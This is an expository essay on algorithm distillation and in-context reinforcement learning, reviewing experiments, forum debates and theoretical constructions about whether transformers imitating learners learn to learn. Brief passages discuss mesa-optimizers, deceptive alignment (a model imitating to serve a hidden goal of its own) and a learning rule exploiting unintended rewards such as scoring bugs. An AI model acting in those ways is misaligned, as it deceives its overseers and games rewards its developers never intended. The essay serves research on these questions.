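A3C runs many copies of an agent at once and improves a single policy from their combined experience. DQN learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. In the dark rooms, the agent observes only its own coordinates. A walk of 20 steps covers at most 21 of the 81 squares in Dark Room, so an agent will usually need several episodes to find the goal. After that, it can improve by going straight there.

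Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the dark rooms and 4,000 for Watermaze. They trained five models with different random seeds and gave each one 20 test tasks, with 1,000 episodes per task in the dark rooms and 160 in Watermaze. Return rose over the episodes in all four environments. As an approximate upper limit, they used RL² networks trained in the environments for a billion steps. Algorithm distillation matched the RL² networks in the dark rooms and came within 13% of them in Watermaze. It also needed less experience on each task than its source algorithms did.

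These models are very small for models that learn to learn. With the settings the paper lists, the transformer layers contain a little over a million weights. In-context learning appeared at every size tested, though deeper and wider models did better. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, also learned in context but less well, so the effect does not require a transformer.

In Dark Room (Hard), the researchers got better results by departing slightly from pure imitation with label smoothing, which shifts some of the target probability from the source's action to the other actions. With five possible actions and the setting they chose, the target probability is 84% for the action the source took and 4% for each of the others. A model trained this way acts more randomly than its source, which plausibly helps it find a goal that gives a reward only once per episode. More smoothing helped up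 to a point.

Dark Key-to-Door is the best test of whether the model can handle new tasks. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of key and door, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in the main training data. The model still became nearly optimal on test tasks that it had mostly never seen. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of training tasks:

- With 1, 9 or 18 tasks, the models did not learn in context on new tasks at all.
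- With 37, 75 or 151, they improved somewhat over 300 episodes but did not do well overall.
- The best models trained on 1,212 or 2,424 tasks, about 18% and 37% of the total.

Imitating a learner is therefore not enough by itself. When there are only a few tasks, a model can presumably lower its loss by memorizing where the rewards are. Learning a general way to search for them becomes worthwhile when there are too many to memorize. Even then, all the tasks share one room and one pair of hidden objects. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that models trained this way learn their teacher's solutions rather than how to learn.

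### Copying experts instead of learners

The improvement may not have come from the learning in the histories, since any transformer with a long context and access to past rewards might improve. Laskin and colleagues tested this with expert distillation, which uses the same network, loss and multi-episode contexts but takes its data from agents that have already finished learning.

Expert distillation mostly failed. On the levers, it beat random pulling on familiar tasks but did not learn reliably. In both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, its return stayed flat or fell over successive episodes. An expert walks straight to the goal, so its record contains no examples of the searching that the model must do at test time. Expert distillation improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where each episode starts at a random spot, because that spot was sometimes next to the key and the model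 found it without searching.

The model trained to imitate experts earned less reward than the model trained on learning histories, even though the experts themselves earned more than the half-trained agents in those histories. Each model learned the process visible in its data. An agent that has finished optimizing can look as if it is just following a fixed route, so a model that imitates it learns to follow routes.

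In another experiment, the researchers gave both kinds of model stretches of the source's training on unseen Dark Room tasks as context, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert play. The expert-distilled model improved a little and then stayed at about the level of the behavior it had been shown. The algorithm-distilled model kept improving until it was nearly optimal, whichever stretch it started from, and it got there faster from a better start. If it had only been copying the behavior in its context, it would have leveled off too.

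A participant in another forum debate distinguished two ways a model can be both an imitator and an optimizer. It can optimize because it copies something that optimizes, or it can imitate because imitating serves some goal of its own. The algorithm distillation experiments are evidence for the first. Whether the model improves depends on its training data, and nothing suggests a separate goal behind the improvement. The second possibility underlies deceptive alignment, and the experiments provide little evidence for or against it.

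### How much history the model needs

If the model learns from its context, it should stop learning when the context is too short to contain any progress. Laskin and colleagues trained versions with different context lengths in one of the small dark rooms (the paper's text and figure caption disagree about which). Improvement first appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. One episode is probably enough for some improvement because, at the beginning of a new episode, the context still contains most of the previous one. Attention maps from a trained model also show it drawing on steps from several earlier episodes when it picks an action.

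This may explain why earlier imitators did not show the effect. Gato, a large DeepMind model that imitated expert agents on many tasks, used contexts much shorter than an episode and adapted to a new task only when given an expert demonstration. Krueger suggests that developers could choose models that cannot represent planning. Similarly, a developer who wants an imitator that doesn't learn from reward could keep its context shorter than an episode. But the model would then be unable to adapt by trial and error, which is often what developers build such a model to do.

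Ma and colleagues tested more directly where the learning is stored. Their models pulled levers 50 times, went through a run of meaningless steps with random actions and no reward, and then pulled the same levers 50 more times. Without the interruption, every model played about as well as UCB. With it, a model with a short context lost its record of the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. A model with a longer context kept the record through an interruption of 50 steps, the length used in training, but did much worse when the interruption grew to 100 or 200. Their own design, which compresses old history into a fixed number of summary vectors, matched UCB at both of the longer delays. So whatever these models learn about a task is stored in the context and is lost when the context is removed.

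### Where the method stops working

Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main limitation. They chose environments that have many tasks, don't show the model which task it faces, and have episodes short enough for several to fit in a transformer's context. This ruled out Atari games, which can run to thousands of steps. Each step takes three positions in the context, for the observation, the action and the reward, so four episodes of 50 steps take 600 positions and four episodes of 1,000 steps take 12,000. The computation a standard transformer needs grows with the square of the context length, so the longer context needs roughly 400 times as much. Current language models handle 12,000 positions easily, but a source algorithm may take thousands of episodes to learn a hard task, and Ma and colleagues still treat context length as the method's bottleneck.

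The choice of training histories also limits what the model can learn. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable. Histories of a strong learner on tasks that never change are clean examples of improvement, but a model trained on them may not learn to notice when a task has changed.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the method that did not work. The model was trained to imitate an algorithm that maximizes reward while keeping a separate cost, such as for hitting hazards, under a limit. In two simulated running tasks with a hidden speed limit, the distilled model's return stayed below zero in every episode. In a driving task with invisible goals and hazards, it rarely reached the goal. Krueger warned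 about the opposite failure, in which a copy optimizes harder than its source. These results are only weak evidence against that warning, because a copy that can barely do the task is too weak to optimize harder than its source.

Kwon and colleagues blame the training histories, which showed a policy improving under one fixed cost limit but not how to search for a hidden goal at low cost or what to do when little of the budget remains. They instead generated histories with a hand-designed teacher that sees only what the student will see. The teacher searches, more boldly when it has more budget left, until it meets its first reward or, in the running tasks, its first cost. Then it switches to the best available behavior that fits the remaining budget. In two of the five environments, a simple grid room and one of the running tasks, students did better on both return and cost when the teacher's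 budget varied between histories than when it was fixed. This teacher is not a reinforcement learning algorithm, although trained controllers carry out its movements in the driving and running tasks. A model can learn adaptive behavior from any source that displays it, including a teacher whose search and caution were designed by hand.

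## The case that the imitator learns a shortcut

A model could produce the rising reward curves in the dark rooms with one short rule and no general learning algorithm. Sam Marks raised this objection soon after the paper by Laskin and colleagues appeared, in a November 2022 forum post titled *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*. Marks had at first read the paper as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer. The tasks were very simple and nearly identical to one another, but many readers thought the researchers had trained a model on a range of Atari games, which then learned an unfamiliar game by trial and error.

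### Going back to where the reward was

The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in which square holds the goal. A single reward identifies that square, because the context also records where the agent was standing. Marks suspects that the model learned roughly this rule: if an earlier episode in the context ended with a reward, go to where the agent was at the end of it, and otherwise wander. The model may also have learned a few refinements, such as trying a different part of the room after a failure. None of this involves planning or weighing exploration against using what is already known.

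The smooth curves in the paper are not evidence against such a rule. Suppose a wandering model has a 20% chance of finding the goal in each episode, and once it has found the goal, it goes straight there in every later episode. Each run jumps from failure to success at a single point, but 20% of runs have made the jump after one episode, 67% after five and 89% after ten, so the average over many runs climbs gradually.

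The rule could also explain why the model kept improving when the researchers started it from a half-trained agent's history. Even a half-trained agent sometimes reaches the goal, and the rule needs only one visit. It might help explain, too, why the model learned from less experience than its source, which had to adjust its weights a little at a time. A commenter on the post found that speed puzzling, since a faithful copy of a slow learner should be slow. The commenter suggested that repeating a successful episode may be such an easy pattern to learn that the model learns it instead of the source's gradual improvement.

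Marks also offers an explanation for why expert distillation fails. Experts reach the goal in every episode, so a model trained on their records never sees a failure and can't learn to respond differently to different rewards. Marks guesses that it picks some goal square familiar from training and keeps walking there, earning nothing unless the true goal lies on the way. Marks agrees with Laskin and colleagues that the expert-distilled model fails because it does not explore. But the algorithm-distilled model may explore only by acting like an untrained agent until it receives a reward. On this account, the comparison between the two models shows only that the training data has to include failures, not that the algorithm-distilled model learned how to learn.

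Marks thinks the objection applies just as well to the paper's other experiments. Dark Key-to-Door needs only a small change, since the model has to remember two squares instead of one. In Watermaze the model must also work out its position from images, but it can presumably learn to do that during training, leaving only the platform's location to learn from the context. The objection applies less well to the levers. If a lever gives a reward only some of the time, one reward does not show that it is the best, so the model has to compare reward rates and keep checking levers it has seldom pulled. A rule for doing that can still be short and useful only for levers, but it is hard to deny that it is a learning algorithm.

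According to Marks, it would be strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer if a model trained only on Dark Room could learn a substantially different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. The Dark Key-to-Door result does not meet this standard, because Laskin and colleagues trained the model in that experiment on keys and doors.

Marks also doubted that the method would matter much for harder problems. In a large environment with a lot of randomness, an agent needs many observations to estimate what its actions do, and old observations keep dropping out of the context. About two years later, when context windows were much longer, Marks still expected the abilities models gain this way to be a "rounding error" compared with those they gain from training.

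Marks inferred the shortcut from the design of the tasks and did not examine a trained model. The argument therefore shows that the reward curves fit both explanations, and only tests of what the models compute can decide between them. The difference matters for safety. A model that follows the shortcut pursues reward in the sense that it returns to what earned reward before, but it does not search through possible plans. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore not count it as an optimizer, and the shortcut would not help it find a loophole in a task where the reward isn't at a fixed place.

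### Frozen weights and a source that keeps changing

Byrnes makes a broader objection in his March 2026 post. He thinks a model with frozen weights could not have copied a powerful learning algorithm, even if the tasks had been hard enough to require one.

Byrnes's examples of "real" continual learning are the human brain and systems like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. These learners permanently change their own weights (or the brain's equivalent). They can go from knowing nothing to being experts, build on what they have learned, and discover things nobody showed them. Byrnes thinks much of the discussion about language models treats continual learning as a problem of losing track of information, to be solved with longer contexts or better notes. He argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a 35-year-old expert.

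Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a transformer that watches a deep Q-network (DQN) learn the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer and let it choose the moves. Byrnes does not expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves until it plays far better than anything it saw, and in a quite different way. He thinks the process that changes a learner is much harder to copy than the learner as it is at one moment, which he considers easy.

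An ideal predictor could do it. Byrnes has in mind Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program and gives a program of $\ell$ bits an initial weight of about $2^{-\ell}$. If the source is one of these programs and gives the record $x$ probability $q(x)$, then the predictor's own probability $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-\ell} q(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log M(x) \;\le\; -\log q(x) + \ell \log 2.$$

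The predictor's total log loss is therefore at most $0.69\,\ell$ nats above that of the source's own program, however long the record is. For a source that takes 100,000 bits to describe, that is about 69,000 nats, or less than 0.0001 nats per step when averaged over a billion steps. So the ideal predictor eventually predicts as the Q-network would, including the changes caused by its weight updates.

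No computer can run this method. A transformer can learn only functions that its forward pass can compute, and with more data it approaches whichever of them is closest to the source. Byrnes sees no reason why that function should contain a different network with its own rule for changing its weights, run for millions of steps. His view would be the same if the transformer could write out its reasoning over 10,000 forward passes. He also doesn't think developers could get around the problem by searching for the right learning algorithm. Even the more ambitious searches of that kind have explored spaces of only about 100 bits, far too few to describe a learning algorithm's source code.

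Byrnes had proposed a way to test the claim in an earlier forum exchange. Researchers would train AlphaZero to a chess rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level, train a transformer on data from every stage of that progress, then freeze the transformer and see whether it could keep improving to 3500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent expects to score about 0.3%, so success would be unmistakable. Byrnes felt very strongly that the transformer would fail. His opponent agreed at first, then said that future imitators could succeed if they could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero.

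Another participant described how a language model might do in text what AlphaZero does. A Go board has 361 points, so a model can write out a position, with an estimate of each move's value, in several hundred tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A context of 200,000 tokens has room for about 200 positions, enough to examine 14 moves and 14 replies to each. The model would use the results to correct its estimates for the original position, and training on the corrected estimates would improve its weights. Byrnes mostly agreed that this could work. But the improvement would come from the weight updates, so the system would be another learning algorithm rather than a frozen imitator.

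Byrnes's argument is most convincing when the source learns a lot. An imitator has to reproduce the source's actions, not its internal workings. In Dark Room, only the location of a square changes from task to task, whereas a Q-network learning Breakout changes its whole way of playing. Success in Dark Room is therefore not a counterexample to Byrnes's argument, and it is weak evidence that the method would work for a source that learns a lot.

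Byrnes is scathing about research on algorithm distillation, which he thinks fails to distinguish between learning *from* a teacher and learning *how to learn* from it. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat a boss in a video game, and then beat it yourself in two, you have learned how to beat that boss. He proposes cutting off the training histories well before the teacher has finished learning, then testing whether the student keeps improving past that point in the same environment, as the teacher would have done. One commenter thought that *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, a paper on students that imitate another algorithm's training histories, had already reported a student that passed this test. The commenter later conceded that the paper's graph was inconclusive, because the student had probably trained on more of the teacher's progress than the graph displayed.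 The commenter still thought, with less confidence, that the paper's students could learn quite different tasks.

### Learning linear algebra from the context

The longest debate under the post was about a thought experiment. Suppose developers removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked it hard questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, even if it also had the notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject.

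He gives two reasons. A sentence in such a textbook usually relates one unfamiliar concept to another, so it means little to a reader who knows neither. The concepts also build on each other, so nobody can understand eigenvectors before understanding matrix multiplication. A person who works through the book for weeks changes as they learn and later understands the same sentences. The model has fixed weights, so it has to make sense of the book again within each forward pass, using a limited number of layers.

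His main opponent in the comments answered that stored context can substitute for updated weights. As a transformer processes text, it saves vectors that each layer computes for each token. These vectors form the key-value cache, which the model uses to process later tokens. The opponent argued that, for the next forward pass, it makes little difference in principle whether useful knowledge is in the weights or in the cache. For example, the model could write a clear explanation of what a matrix is, and the vectors saved at the final period could represent the concept for later use.

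Byrnes replied that information in a transformer only moves upward through the layers. If the model computes a concept in layer 30, later tokens can use it only from layer 31 on. A chain of ten new concepts, each taking eight layers, would need 80 layers.

The opponent agreed about a single pass but pointed out that written reasoning avoids the limit. Each token the model writes comes from its last layer and is fed back into its first, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to a million layer-steps in sequence. But only the chosen token is fed back, which carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000, while the vectors inside a large model contain thousands of numbers.

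Byrnes thinks the model's own writing only makes the textbook longer. In some later pass, the model still has to read the longer book and produce a useful next token, and he doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within a single pass. His opponent thought a suitable text might exist for some model in the near future. On this view, reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use, to produce several versions, and to look for another when one doesn't help. The process might be messy and very inefficient, as was the human discovery of linear algebra.

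They disagree about how many layers a model needs to recover a concept from a good explanation of it. If working out what a matrix is takes 30 layers but understanding a well-written summary takes three, notes can replace much of the learning. If understanding the summary takes nearly as many layers as the original discovery, Byrnes is right. Neither side had measurements, though Byrnes's opponent accepted that the models of the time were bad at recovering concepts from explanations.

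The opponent also questioned whether learning this deep is necessary, arguing that automating AI research might not require a new field on the scale of linear algebra, since models already know the existing fields well and many improvements are easy to make. Another commenter observed that eight-hour software tasks involve some learning, such as navigating unfamiliar code, and that ten years earlier Byrnes's argument would have seemed to rule them out. Byrnes would not call that learning. He said a person who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by combining things they already knew. He may be right, but a model could still do considerable good or harm by recombining existing knowledge.

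Other commenters objected to the post's title. They noted that the limit on layers comes from the transformer's design and would apply however the model was trained. A recurrent network might do better, because it carries its hidden state forward without reducing it to a token. Byrnes replied that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its hidden state could in principle imitate another network's weight updates, but that training would never find such a solution in practice. He also confirmed that he believes the broader claim that no training method can teach a frozen model to learn in this sense. If so, the argument cannot show that imitation is milder than reward maximization, because it applies equally to a frozen model trained for reward.

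### Byrnes's evidence and the results of 2026

Byrnes based his prediction partly on the observation that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. That is much harder to maintain at the end of 2026. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026) describes a proof found with ChatGPT. In it, the mathematician Terence Tao credits the work with "a new way to think about large numbers", though he leaves its long-term importance open. In August, Anthropic's model Claude produced a result related to the distribution of prime numbers. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one. That same month, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still judged models nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians,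 though it ranked some of the models' results with the work of PhD researchers.

These successes are weak evidence about pure imitation, because developers also train the leading models by reinforcement learning. They count against Byrnes's broader view of what models with frozen weights can do, but they don't refute it. A model that finds a new idea in number theory already has the rest of number theory in its weights, whereas the thought experiment removes a whole field. Claude also wasn't working in isolation in August, since Anthropic reports that it reached the result after "some encouraging prompts".

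Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford have run an experiment closer to the one Byrnes imagined. They built talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model, from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931 (Willison, 2026), so its training data included nothing about computer programming. In *Introducing talkie*, they describe giving models of this kind a standard set of Python problems, with other Python functions in the context as examples. They allowed 100 attempts at each problem and compared the results with those of models of the same design trained on the web. In one success, the context contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that decodes it.

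The model did use a notation that was absent from training. But the decoding function is almost a copy of the encoding function, with a plus sign changed to a minus, and a model can make that change without understanding much about programs. Byrnes's prediction is about harder questions, where the answer depends on several new concepts. A stronger test would require programs unlike any of the examples.

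### Adding the missing ability

If Byrnes is right, a pure imitator is safer in one respect, since it can't develop abilities far beyond those in its data. But it is also less useful, so developers would have a strong reason to add the learning it lacks. Byrnes raised this problem in the earlier exchange with someone who hoped to base a safety plan on imitating humans. Suppose developers train a Pac-Man agent on the games of people who were always kind to the ghosts, then train it further by reinforcement learning on the score. It will soon stop being kind to the ghosts, so the argument that imitation is safe applies only to the agent before this further training.

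His opponent had in mind a different system, which would update its weights as it ran but whose only training objective would be to imitate people, including the way they learn. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if developers had already written down a family of learning algorithms that included the human one, because imitation could then select it. In that case, developers would have to build most of the learning algorithm themselves, and the imitator would inherit whatever the people it copied went on to learn.

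## Does the model run a learning rule or recognize the task?

A model whose reward rises in context may be running a learning rule, a procedure that uses a record of actions and rewards to choose better actions. It may instead be recognizing the task, which means identifying which kind of training task it faces and doing what worked there. On familiar tasks, reward rises the same way in both cases. On an unfamiliar task, a model running a learning rule should still improve if the rule suits the task, while a model that recognizes tasks should settle on behavior that suited some training task, even if that behavior now earns little reward. The difference matters for safety because a general learning rule would also work on rewards that developers never intended, such as points from a bug in a scoring program.

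The distinction comes from research on language models, where *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls the two abilities task recognition and task learning. A language model shown film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" can recognize sentiment classification, which it knows from training, and give sensible answers without learning anything from the labels. If the labels are meaningless symbols, the model has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which kind of review. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training.

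A model can also learn a rule that works for only one family of tasks. Earlier research had found that transformers trained on enough linear functions, roughly 16,000 to 33,000, could fit new linear functions from examples in the context. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) reports that training such models on more linear functions, up to a million, did not improve their performance on quadratic functions or small neural networks. These models predicted numbers rather than acting for reward, but a model trained on dark rooms could be similarly limited, able to find a goal anywhere in a dark room but unable to learn anything else.

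### The best imitator as a mixture over tasks

Let $x$ be the record so far, $M$ the task, and $\rho(M)$ the share of training histories that come from that task. The imitator with the lowest log loss gives each action $a$ the probability $P(a \mid x)$ that the source takes it, averaged over all the tasks that could have produced the record. Ma and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split this into two factors:

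$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, M), \qquad P(M \mid x) = \frac{\rho(M)\, P(x \mid M)}{\sum_{M'} \rho(M')\, P(x \mid M')}.$$

The first factor is the probability of each task given the record, and the second is what the source would do next on that task. They conclude that algorithm distillation performs posterior sampling, in which the model draws a task at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were the real one.

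The formula is correct, but the conclusion is misleading for the sources that they define. Their source is a rule $\phi$ that maps the record to action probabilities, so it doesn't know the task either. Given the same record, it acts the same way on every task, and $P(a \mid x, M)$ is just $\phi(a \mid x)$. The task probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\sum_M P(M \mid x)\, \phi(a \mid x) = \phi(a \mid x).$$

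The task cancels out of the prediction, and the ideal imitator is the source's own algorithm. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) reaches the same result for algorithm distillation. If the source is a posterior sampler, the imitator will be one too, but imitation adds no inference about the task.

Many sources also have a hidden state, such as the weights of a network that is still learning. If those weights depend only on the recorded experience and the source's own random choices, the imitator has to infer them, but being told the task wouldn't help. The environment's contribution to the probability of the record is the same for every setting of the weights, so it cancels when the imitator infers them. Knowing the task helps when the hidden state contains information from outside the record. For example, A3C trains many agents together. If a record covers only one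 of them, that agent may suddenly head for a goal that another agent found, and an imitator can predict this better if it can guess where the goal is.

The task also matters when the context window cuts off the beginning of the record, because the source chose its action using experience that the imitator can't see, and that experience depended on the task. Ma and colleagues object to short windows because the imitator infers the task less accurately from them. For the kind of source they define, short windows are also why the imitator needs to infer the task.

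### Training on the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained what they call a Decision-Pretrained Transformer on actions chosen with knowledge of the task. Each training example gives the model a record of interactions with a task, which can come from random play, and a situation in that task. The model is trained to predict the best action in that situation.

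Here the second factor in the mixture does depend on the task, because the best action differs between tasks. The ideal model therefore gives each action the probability that it is the best one, given the record. This is true posterior sampling, known for levers as Thompson sampling. The source always picks the best lever and never explores, but an empty record doesn't identify that lever, so the model explores by spreading its choices over the levers. As rewards come in, the probabilities concentrate on one lever and the model explores less.

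Lee and colleagues tested this on machines with five levers. Each lever's average reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. They trained the model on records of up to 500 pulls, chosen with random preferences for some levers. When picking the best lever from a fixed record, the model matched Thompson sampling and clearly beat a rule that picks the lever with the highest average so far. When it made its own pulls, it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms. It also coped with noise levels absent from training and, in simple navigation tasks, with new goals and dynamics. These are fairly mild changes, since the tasks kept the same general form.

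In one experiment, the rewards of different levers were related through hidden features. The model learned to use this relation as well as an algorithm designed for it, although the records came from an algorithm that didn't use it. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the model also earned more reward than algorithm distillation in Dark Key-to-Door. But training it requires the best action for every example, which developers often don't have. Lin and colleagues also analyze a version that estimates the best action from the whole record, including what happened later.

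### One failed pull

An example with two levers shows how much the kind of imitation matters. Suppose two tasks are equally common. In one, the left lever gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and the right lever does so on 20%. In the other, these probabilities are swapped. The record contains one pull of the left lever, which gave no reward.

Suppose also that the source learner chooses its first lever at random. If that pull fails, it switches levers 90% of the time. Late in its run, it pulls the better lever 95% of the time, whether or not its last pull succeeded. The table shows what the ideal imitator does in four cases.

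| What the model learned to predict | Its probability that left is better | Its probability of pulling left next |
|---|---|---|
| The learner, from the full record | 20% | 10% |
| The learner late in its run, from the last pull only | 83% | 79% |
| An expert that always pulls the better lever | 100% | 100% |
| The better lever, from random pulls | 20% | 20% |

With the full record, the model switches 90% of the time because the learner does. The model would switch just as often in either task, so the 20% does not affect its choice.

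When only the last pull is visible, a lever that just failed still looks like the better one, because a learner that has settled is 19 times as likely to pull the better lever as the worse one, and this outweighs one failure. That inference is right when the learner made the pull, but during a rollout the model made it. If the model picked the lever at random, the failure is evidence against that lever, yet the model still predicts as if a settled learner had chosen it.

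If the source is an expert, the model can't correct this mistake. An expert would have pulled left only if left were better, so no number of failures changes the model's prediction. This may partly explain why expert distillation gave flat reward curves. It also fits Marks's guess that such a model keeps walking to a goal square from its training data. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer avoids the problem because the pulls in its training records carry no information about which lever is better, so only the rewards count as evidence.

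Posterior sampling has its own weakness when the real task is not in the mixture. Suppose the left lever pays 60% of the time and the right lever 90%. The ideal model for the two original tasks multiplies the odds that left is better by four after every success on the left lever, and divides them by four after every failure. Left succeeds more often than it fails, so these odds can keep rising as the model pulls left. In about 14% of runs, the model settles on the left lever permanently, even though the right one pays more. UCB would not get stuck, because its bonus would eventually lead it to try the right lever again. An imitator of UCB should recover too, if it has learned UCB's rule.

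### What a transformer can represent

The mixture formula describes the best prediction, but it does not guarantee that a transformer can compute it or that training will find it. Lin and colleagues prove a bound that covers part of this gap. For algorithm distillation, the difference in expected total reward between the source and the trained model is at most

$$c\,T^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right),$$

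where $n$ is the number of training histories, $T$ is their length, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different behaviors the network could produce, and $c$ is a constant. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best available setting of the network's weights is from the source. If it is zero, enough data makes the gap as small as one likes, but histories twice as long require at least 16 times as many of them to keep the same guarantee.

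The result assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss. It also concerns reward averaged over the training distribution of tasks, so it gives no guarantee for tasks unlike those. For the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the bound has an extra factor that grows as the training records differ more from the model's own play. If the records contain random pulls of two levers and the ideal model always pulls the same one, that factor is about 1,000 after 20 pulls. Lee and colleagues' models did much better than such a bound would suggest.

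Lin and colleagues show that $\varepsilon$ can be small by constructing weights that make a transformer imitate particular algorithms. One is a smoothed version of UCB-VI, which plans in a small environment and gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The construction needs $2H+8$ layers, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For Dark Room that is 48 layers, and the vectors in each layer would have on the order of 650,000 entries. Laskin and colleagues' transformer layers contained only a little over a million weights in total, so their model could not have been running this construction. It could still have been running a different learning rule, or the same one in a more compact form.

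Other constructions are much smaller. Several use temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating how much future reward to expect from each situation. After moving from situation $s$ to $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, the method updates its estimate $v(s)$ to

$$v(s) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. For example, if $v(s)=0.5$, $v(s')=0.8$, $r=0$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the new estimate is 0.61. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, construct a transformer in which each layer performs one round of such updates on all the experience in the context. They use the standard form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, whereas earlier proofs had used a simplified form. With these weights, a 15-layer network estimated values more accurately as its context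 grew, on 300 randomly generated tasks. Their proof that the estimates converge requires each situation to put nearly all its attention on earlier visits to the same situation, more than 95% if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

A transformer can also repeat the update by writing out intermediate steps. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction in which a single layer adds an improved set of value weights to the context at each step. The error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor that depends on how much experience the context contains. Each step passes on a whole vector, so the single-token bottleneck from the debate over linear algebra doesn't arise.

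These constructions answer part of Byrnes's objection. A forward pass can contain another learner with its own rule for changing its weights, at least if that learner computes a simple weighted sum of given features. Byrnes was asking about a deep network that learns its own features over millions of steps, and the proofs don't cover anything close to such a network.

A model can also run such a rule without storing everything that happened. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compresses 2,000 steps in an environment with 24 situations into 12 summary tokens that reproduce 30 rounds of temporal-difference updates exactly. The compressed version takes up 2.5 kilobytes, compared with 383 kilobytes for an earlier construction that keeps every step.

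### Whether training finds it

Both teams led by Xie prove that their weights are a global minimizer of a training loss, so no other weights have a lower loss. Other weights may do equally well, and training may end at different weights. Their training objectives also concern accurate value estimates rather than imitation. Xie, Chandra and colleagues remark that it is less surprising for a network's forward pass to resemble a known algorithm when the network has been trained to match that algorithm.

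In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) also analyze the training itself. They consider two algorithms that improve a policy as well as evaluate it. SARSA learns the value of each action, and actor-critic learns a policy alongside its value estimates. For each algorithm, they prove that a one-layer transformer with simplified attention converges to weights that perform the update exactly, if the training tasks are varied enough and the initial weights are close enough to the solution. In their experiments, trained networks developed the predicted structure and earned close to the best possible reward on new, randomly generated tasks.

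The training signal is much stronger than in algorithm distillation, though. Liang and Lai give the transformer the teacher's current value weights and train it to output the updated ones, whereas an algorithm-distilled model is never given those weights.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, tested whether training on actions can be enough. They describe a learning algorithm by its state (what it remembers), its update (how new evidence changes the state) and its decision rule. They then trained six-layer transformers to predict the actions of three algorithms whose states they could compute exactly:

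- A Bayesian planner has to identify a hidden answer. It can pay to use noisy tools before it commits to an answer, and it calculates the best sequence of choices from its current beliefs and remaining budget.
- UCB plays a machine with four levers and keeps track of how often it has pulled each one and what it paid.
- Q-learning acts in random environments with five situations and three actions. It keeps a table of 15 values and updates one entry at a time.

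After training, they froze each transformer and fitted a linear decoder to read the algorithm's state from the network's internal activity. They then checked whether the decoded state matched the true one and whether it changed after new evidence as the algorithm's update requires. The table gives the errors, with those of an untrained transformer in parentheses. The action error is the average difference between the model's and the source's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the state and the update, always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

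| Source | Action error | State error | Update error | Action error on longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian planner | 0.018 (0.760) | 0.013 (1.000) | 0.019 (0.691) | 0.031 (0.732) |
| UCB | 0.009 (0.490) | 0.006 (1.000) | 0.008 (0.308) | about 0.019 (0.481) |
| Q-learning | 0.016 (0.408) | 0.011 (0.895) | 0.017 (0.216) | 0.067 (0.490) |

The models matched the actions closely, and their internal activity contained an accurate copy of a state they had never seen during training. Memorized tasks can't explain this, because new tasks were generated throughout. The update results are somewhat less impressive than they look, particularly for Q-learning, where an untrained network already scores 0.216, probably because one step changes only one of the 15 values.

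Two controls support the decoding results. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between histories, the state and update errors rose to between 0.70 and 1.15. When they shuffled the true states the decoder had to predict, the state error rose to about 1, so the decoder wasn't producing the right answers by itself.

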